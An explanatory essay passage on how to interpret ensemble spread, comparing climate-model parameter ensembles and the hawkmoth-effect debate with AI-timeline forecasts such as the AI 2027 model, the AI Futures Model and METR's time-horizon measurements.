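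From 2,578 simulations, the team removed duplicates and runs whose temperature drifted, and averaged runs that differed only in their starting states. This left 414 versions of the model. Six of those cooled after carbon dioxide doubled because of the simplified ocean, so the team excluded them too. The rest had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C. Most were close to the standard model's 3.4°C, and 4.2% were above 8°C.

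The long upper tail comes partly from the way warming depends on feedbacks:

sensitivity = Q/λ

Q is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre in this model. The feedback parameter λ (lambda) is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.1, the sensitivity is 3.4°C. It falls to 2.3°C if λ is 0.5 higher and rises to 6.2°C if λ is 0.5 lower.

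Stainforth and colleagues also used the volunteers' simulations to test the assumption that parameter effects add up. They added the separate effects on λ and compared the resulting predictions with the runs. The predicted sensitivities were systematically too low, and more than 20% of the predictions were off by more than two standard errors. Murphy and colleagues had checked their method against 13 runs with several changed parameters and allowed for the error they found, but the highest sensitivity in those runs was only 4.9°C. Their method may therefore have made high sensitivities look less likely than the model implies.

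### Weighting members by past climate

An ensemble built from expert ranges can include versions that simulate today's climate badly. Murphy and colleagues therefore compared each version with observations of 32 features of the present climate. They divided each error by the normal variation from year to year and combined the results into one number, the Climate Prediction Index (CPI). They weighted each version by exp(−CPI²/2), so a version with an index of 2 counts about 12 times as much as one with an index of 3.

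This weighting resembles Bayes' rule, but the index averages the 32 squared errors, while the probability of 32 independent observations would depend on their sum. With a sum, the version with an index of 2 would count about 10³⁴ times as much as the other, and a few versions would get nearly all the weight. The 32 features are not independent, so the right weighting lies somewhere between these two. The team lacked the error statistics needed to find it.

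A test of whether the index was informative treated each model version in turn as the real climate. When one version predicted another's sensitivity poorly, its index was 2.7 times more likely to be poor than good. The test used versions of a single model, so it could not show whether the index would work for the real climate.

The weights raised the median to 3.5°C and changed the range only a little. Results from the climateprediction.net ensemble depended more on the choice of method. The last two rows of the table show two later analyses of the same simulations, both reported by the IPCC.

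| Ensemble | Use of past climate | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | None | 1.9 to 5.3°C |
| Murphy and colleagues | Weights from 32 features of the present climate | 2.4 to 5.4°C |
| climateprediction.net | Unstable runs removed | 1.9 to 11.5°C (all versions) |
| climateprediction.net | Statistical link between sensitivity and several present-day patterns | 2.2 to 6.8°C |
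| climateprediction.net | Statistical link between sensitivity and the seasonal swing in temperature | 1.5 to 6.4°C |

All the ranges except the third are 5–95% ranges. Stainforth and colleagues had found no reason to reject the most sensitive versions. They checked annual averages of five quantities, including temperature and rainfall, and every version's overall error was within or below the range for other leading climate models. The seasonal swing was a stricter test because most high-sensitivity versions exaggerated it.

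Such a link can be specific to one model. Across models built by different research centres, the size of the seasonal swing did not predict sensitivity. A forecaster who uses the link to discard ensemble members therefore has to assume that the real climate behaves like the model in which it was found.

### Testing the spread against today's climate

Climate scientists have also applied rank histograms to these ensembles. They have only one present-day climate to compare with, so they rank the observed value among the ensemble members at each location instead of on each day. A global map provides only about ten independent comparisons.

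The table shows results for nine features of the climate, such as temperature, rainfall, air pressure and radiation, in ensembles from three models. Its last column gives the approximate range of climate sensitivity for each model with perturbed parameters.

| Model | Members | Parameters changed | Features that failed the test | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadSM3 (Met Office) | 128 | 31 | 3 of 9 | 1.3 to 5.2°C |
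| MIROC3.2 (Japan) | 32 | 13 | 6 of 9 | 3.7 to 9.8°C |
| CAM3.1 (United States) | 100 | 15 | 8 of 9 | 2.2 to 3.2°C |

The Met Office ensemble did best, perhaps because it varied more parameters. All three failed on air pressure and on the sunlight Earth reflects under clear skies. Both depend largely on winds, water vapour and dust, but the modellers had mainly perturbed clouds. When the testers pooled all nine features, the histograms were U-shaped, which indicates too little spread.

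Ensembles of models from different research centres passed nearly all the tests, and their histograms were slightly domed. These models differ in their formulas as well as their parameter values, so the comparison suggests that the missing spread is largely model error. An eight-member ensemble built by swapping whole formulas for clouds, convection and vertical mixing also came closer to a flat histogram, but an ensemble that small is a weak test.

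The sensitivities are stronger evidence of model error. The ranges from MIROC3.2 and CAM3.1 do not overlap, so at least one of them must miss the real value.

A match between an ensemble's spread and observations of the present climate is weaker evidence about its projections than a mismatch. Modellers tune their models to those observations, so they are not an independent check. An ensemble can also have the right spread for today's rainfall but the wrong spread for the response to carbon dioxide.

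### Small and large parameter uncertainty

Full climate models are too slow for anyone to vary all their parameters in thousands of runs. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025), in *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*, used a model with only five equations instead. Three describe the atmosphere and two describe the ocean. The equation for the strength of the westerly wind, X, is

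dX/dt = −Y² − Z² − aX + a(F₀ + F₁T)

Y and Z measure large eddies that carry heat towards the pole, and T is the difference in ocean temperature between the equator and the pole. F₀ is the heating contrast between the equator and the pole, a is how quickly the wind dies down, and F₁ is the ocean's influence on the wind. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth imitated climate change by raising the average of F₀ from 7 to 8 over 100 years.

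One study compared two kinds of ensemble with 1,001 members each. In one, the members differed only in their starting states, by about 1%. In the other, all members started from the same state but differed by about 1% in up to 14 of the model's 16 parameters. The study calls uncertainty this small "micro".

Varying two related parameters gave nearly the same spread as varying the starting state. When all 14 varied, the increase in standard deviation reached 350% or more for ocean temperature and exceeded 250% for the 30-year average of the wind, so the parameter ensemble was about 4.5 times as wide as the starting-state ensemble for temperature and 3.5 times as wide for wind. (The abstract describes these increases as "over 2.5-3.5 times higher".) By year 120, about 20% of the parameter ensemble's members had an ocean temperature more than three standard deviations from the mean of the starting-state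 ensemble.

Members that differ only in their starting states share the same long-run climate but pass through its states in different orders. Members with different parameter values each have a slightly different climate, and these differences remain after 30 years of averaging.

Most of the extra spread came from one parameter, the reference temperature difference between land and sea, which the team had left out of its first selection. Modellers usually perturb the few parameters they expect to matter, so an ensemble from a full climate model could also miss an important one.

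De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth see no reason in principle why full climate models should behave differently. However, the exact ratios are unlikely to be the same, because they depend on the choice of 1% perturbations. The two kinds of ensemble might look much more alike if the perturbations were a tenth as large. The small model also has more parameters than variables, while a full model has millions of variables. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, parameter changes accounted for most of the spread in warming, but natural variability contributed much more to the spread in rainfall and air pressure, especially outside the tropics.

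"Macro" uncertainty is about as large as the parameter value. Modellers face it when they have tuned a parameter to make up for a missing process, because the tuned value may be far from the real one. Doubling or halving F₁ moved the results only slightly, but a one-eighth change in the parameter that controls how the wind moves the eddies switched the model from chaotic behaviour to a regular cycle. A few ensemble members that change in this way can distort the statistics of the ensemble. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth therefore advise modellers to decide what behaviour they will accept before they run the ensemble.

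### Four readings of the spread

The Met Office treated the spread as a probability distribution. According to *Perturbed parameter ensembles*, it designed its experiments to provide climate scenarios with quantified uncertainty for the UK and other regions. UK Climate Projections' *Climate change projections* (2010) then gave the public probabilistic projections for land and sea. An engineer sizing a drain needs some estimate of how likely heavier rain is, so a range without probabilities gives little help. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that their distribution depends on the structure of their model, the choice of parameters and the experts' ranges.

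One objection is that "equally likely" has no fixed meaning for a parameter. Suppose experts think ice in clouds falls at between 0.5 and 2 metres a second. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance of a speed above 1 metre a second is 67%. A modeller could just as well write the formula with the time that ice takes to fall one metre, which is also between 0.5 and 2 seconds. If every time is equally likely, the chance of a speed above 1 metre a second is 33%. Good data would make this choice unimportant, but the climate record constrains many parameters only weakly. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth see the arbitrary nature of parameter space as a barrier that nobody has begun to remove. They want modellers to say clearly when they cannot supply probabilities that are good enough for decisions.

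Stainforth and colleagues read their ensemble as a set of possibilities that nobody could yet rule out. They declined to give a probability distribution because the share of members at each sensitivity depended on which parameters they had perturbed. About 4% of versions had sensitivities above 8°C, but all of these had a changed entrainment coefficient, which controls how storm clouds mix with the surrounding air. On this reading, planners should still consider warming that large, even though the 4% is not a probability. Deciding what to rule out is difficult, because the high-sensitivity versions passed a comparison with annual averages but did much worse against the seasonal cycle.

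Murphy and colleagues also described their range as a lower limit on the uncertainty, which would probably grow once ensembles included different model structures. The U-shaped histograms support this interpretation. It applies less well to an ensemble that has not been narrowed by comparison with past climate. The full climateprediction.net range was wider than both ranges that later analyses drew from it, so it was not a lower limit. Even after narrowing, a range from one model may be centred in the wrong place.

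The most modest reading treats the ensemble as a sensitivity study, which shows how a model responds to changes in its parameters. Stainforth and colleagues also mention this use, which helps scientists decide what to measure and which formulas to improve. The results for the entrainment coefficient and the land–sea temperature difference are useful in this way however the real climate behaves, but they do not show how much the Earth will warm.

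### Can a tiny model error ruin the probabilities?

Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that better sampling could ever justify interpreting ensemble spread as probability. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's structure compromises its probability forecasts.

Their example is a pond in which r is the number of fish as a share of the maximum. A forecaster believes that next week's value is

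s = 4r(1 − r)

The true value is slightly lower. With the settings they chose, their equation simplifies to

s − 0.02 × s(1 − s)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with the true state of the pond and ran them forward with both rules. After two and four weeks, the two distributions largely overlapped. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the forecaster gave high probabilities to events that did not happen.

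The model is chaotic, and small differences double every week on average. An error of 0.005 grows to about 0.64 after seven doublings, which is most of the possible range. Frigg and colleagues call the damage from small model errors the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the growth of small errors in the starting state. They argue that forecasters can handle the butterfly effect with an ensemble of starting states but have no comparable remedy for the hawkmoth effect.

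The example is correct, but its result depends on the set-up. The doubling widens the ensemble as fast as it enlarges the model error. If the starting values had been uncertain by ten times the weekly model error, the model error would have shifted the ensemble by no more than about a tenth of its width. A forecaster who suspected the model was wrong could add a random error of about 0.005 every week, much as ECMWF varies its model's physics during a run. The ensemble would then widen by roughly as much as the model error shifts it. Weather forecasters can find the right size for this random error by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but climate scientists cannot do so for projections a century ahead.

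A model's accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. The pond forecast is for one particular week, while a climate projection describes typical conditions over decades. The two fish rules behave almost identically in the long run. For any range of r, the share of weeks the population spends in that range differs between the rules by only about 1% in relative terms. A projection of the pond's "climate" would therefore have been very accurate.

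Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have replied to Frigg's group in a series of papers. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg 2016) describes the case against climate models as an argument by analogy and defends distinctions that weaken it. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg 2017) concentrates on the mathematics. Frigg's group relies on results showing that most nonlinear models lack structural stability, which means that some arbitrarily small change to a model's equations would alter its overall pattern of behaviour. The butterfly effect, as scientists usually understand it, is a much stronger condition, under which almost all nearby starting states move apart exponentially fast. Nabergall and colleagues argue that a lack of structural stability does not imply a comparable condition for small changes to the equations, and that there is no natural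 way to define "almost all" for a collection of possible models.

They accept that small differences between models sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted landfall in New York, while an American ensemble sent the storm out to sea. But they say such cases are not the norm, and that modellers find that small changes, such as retuning a parameter, seldom change a model's climate much. They conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence case by case, and they reject the demand that every modeller first prove that small differences do not have large effects.

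*An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) defends the original argument against these criticisms, claiming that structural error places limits in principle on the probability forecasts of structurally unstable models. Even if this is true, it does not show how much structural error degrades a given model's forecasts, which a planner needs to know.

The climate ensembles support examining the effects of model error case by case. In the five-equation model, doubling one parameter hardly mattered, but changing another by an eighth turned chaos into a regular cycle. Structural differences can also have large effects in full models, as the separate ranges from MIROC3.2 and CAM3.1 show. But those two models differ by far more than a tiny error, so they are evidence of ordinary model error, not of the hawkmoth effect.

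## What does spread mean when the parameter distributions are chosen by judgement?

Murphy and colleagues took their parameter ranges from experts, but most of their equations came from physics, and they could compare each version of the model with the present climate. People who forecast AI progress often have neither advantage. They rely largely on judgement to choose both the parameter ranges and the shape of the curve that the parameters describe. The spread of such an ensemble shows what the forecasters' beliefs imply when combined. It will match the actual forecast errors only if those beliefs are well calibrated.

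### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied a Monte Carlo model of when the first big step, the superhuman coder, might arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

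The model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time that skilled people need for it. In early 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The simpler version of the model produces each member in four steps:

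1. Draw the time that the horizon takes to double. About 80% of draws lie between 2.5 and 9 months, centred near 4.5.
2. Draw the shape of the growth curve. The chance is 45% that the doubling time stays constant (exponential growth), 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that growth slows.
3. Draw the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland centred this on tasks that take a person 10 years, Jurkovic on tasks that take 1.5 months.
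4. Run the curve forward until it reaches that horizon, with progress speeding up as AI helps with the research, and add some months for the AI to become cheap and fast.

The forecasters preferred a second version, which starts from the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and adds several delays, each drawn from a log-normal distribution. Lifland's 80% range for the RE-Bench date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland's range was about four times as wide, and because both had seen the same scores, the difference came from their judgement. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the simpler version and December 2028 in the preferred one.

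### Why the median run differs from the run with median parameters

Suppose a forecast adds two delays, and each is equally likely to last 2, 4 or 12 months. If both delays take their median value of 4 months, the total is 8 months. The nine equally likely combinations give 4, 6, 6, 8, 14, 14, 16, 16 and 24 months, so the median of the runs is 14 months. The distributions have long right tails, and one long delay is enough to make the total long. Mixing several growth curves has a similar effect, because each run uses only one of them.

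The most likely year, or mode, can differ from both figures. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers confused these measures when they compared the old mode, 2027, with a run of a newer model at median parameters and reported the difference as a delay. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

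### Does the growth curve decide the result?

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how many months each curve takes, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours and leaving out any speed-up from AI's help with research.

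| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The superexponential curve reaches Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds only eight months apart, but other parameters still matter. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 months when the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and after 90 months when it takes 9. The horizon also becomes infinite after 90 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each doubling is only 5% shorter. The original model fixed the 10% and the 15-minute starting horizon in every run, so its spread included no uncertainty about either.

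Titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The two fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. An ensemble that samples parameters for only one curve leaves out the possibility that the other is right.

Lifland and his co-authors agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended the superexponential one. They define the horizon relative to people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of computing, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also argue that long tasks depend on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. They would pair a much shorter starting horizon, such as the nanosecond one, with a longer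 first doubling time, which moves the whole curve later.

These arguments support faster growth eventually but don't establish when it begins. Lifland guessed it would begin at horizons of weeks to months, well beyond the data available at the time. The forecasters also acknowledged several errors. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters replied that an imperfect explicit model is still better than intuition alone.

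### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a successor, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Each run tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of the coding, which speeds up further growth.

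The original version used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author weights the three methods by judgement, and the program mixes the results.

A simplified form of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the target uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. If the present uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, the forecast would be 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the present uplift, which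 researchers find hard to measure.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed their views.

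The authors then adjust the output by hand. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the milestone is not reached by January 2035.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's record of its authors' median dates for AGI goes back several years:

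| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

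Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

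An outcome that far into the tail suggests the August distribution was too narrow or centred too low, but the outcome is itself an estimate. If AI's share is 80% throughout, METR's range for total acceleration corresponds to AI speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these runs was February 2027. Runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates. Keeping only matching runs is a strict form of weighting members by how well they fit the data, and it is reliable only if the model's structure is right. If the August model missed something structural, the remaining runs have parameter values that compensate for the fault, and their later forecasts may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault and reached no firm conclusion. Simple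 extrapolations without the full model gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the figure of 1.7. If Anthropic doubled its computing power for experiments relative to trend, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. He also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the newest AI. By his calculation, those answers imply that AI speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates have moved closer, but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

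### A range that comes from data

METR's own error bars come from a bootstrap. Its test has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks. METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the AI's attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. The interval is this wide partly because the test had few long tasks. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models (METR, 2026).

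Unlike Lifland's and Jurkovic's ranges, this interval narrows as more data arrive, and anyone with the data can reproduce it. But it covers only the chance variation in which tasks and attempts METR used. METR also treats human completion times as exact. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for their uncertainty, the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

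The choice of statistical model is another source of error. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that capping tasks at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Equal numbers of doublings therefore don't represent equal progress, which weakens any argument based on the shape of the curve.

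A bootstrap interval also assumes the form of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months under exponential growth, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At those rates, the horizon would take 60 to 83 months to grow from 15 minutes to 10 years. It takes only 37 months on the superexponential curve in the table above, which the same data cannot rule out. The interval also cannot show whether a 10-year horizon on METR's tasks would amount to a superhuman coder.

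### Testing a forecast of a single event

A superhuman coder will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't use a rank histogram to check their forecasts of its arrival. They can still collect evidence about their distributions beforehand.

Interim milestones are one source of evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. By August 2026 the estimate was 70–90%. The result depends on the measure, however. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI, and found that its horizons at 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those inside either company. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, so a forecaster has to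 say in advance which of the two the forecast describes.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to prepare such a test for someone else's forecast. It turns Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" into a precise claim and sets out the milestones that would have to come first. Milestones test a distribution best when the forecaster publishes a probability for each one, as the AI Futures Model did for the speed-up in November 2026. They provide less evidence about later stages because, as Tadepalli points out, faster AI research does not show whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else.

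Repeated forecasts of the same event are another source of evidence. If a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. For an event with a starting probability p, the squared changes in a calibrated forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. At 30% this is 0.21, or about five changes of 20 percentage points. One forecast can exceed this total by chance, so the test needs many questions. Lifland's AGI median fell from 2060 to 2031 in four years, with every recorded change in the same direction, which suggests that he was slow to respond to the evidence. Both authors' medians then moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

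A distribution may not narrow steadily as data arrive. One of the model's authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project that uncertainty should fall on average, but could grow if progress looks slow, because the probability then spreads over more years in the right tail.

People who supply parameter ranges can also test their judgement on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. They could give 90% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities, such as next quarter's benchmark scores or company revenues. If they are well calibrated, on average two of the answers will fall outside their ranges, and five or more will do so only about 4% of the time. Lifland had an informal test of this kind in 2022, when AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, rose much faster than he had forecast. He moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. Anyone whose ranges prove too narrow can widen the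 parameter distributions before running the model. Forecasting next quarter's scores well is weaker evidence of good judgement about questions such as when growth becomes superexponential, because no past case resembles that change.
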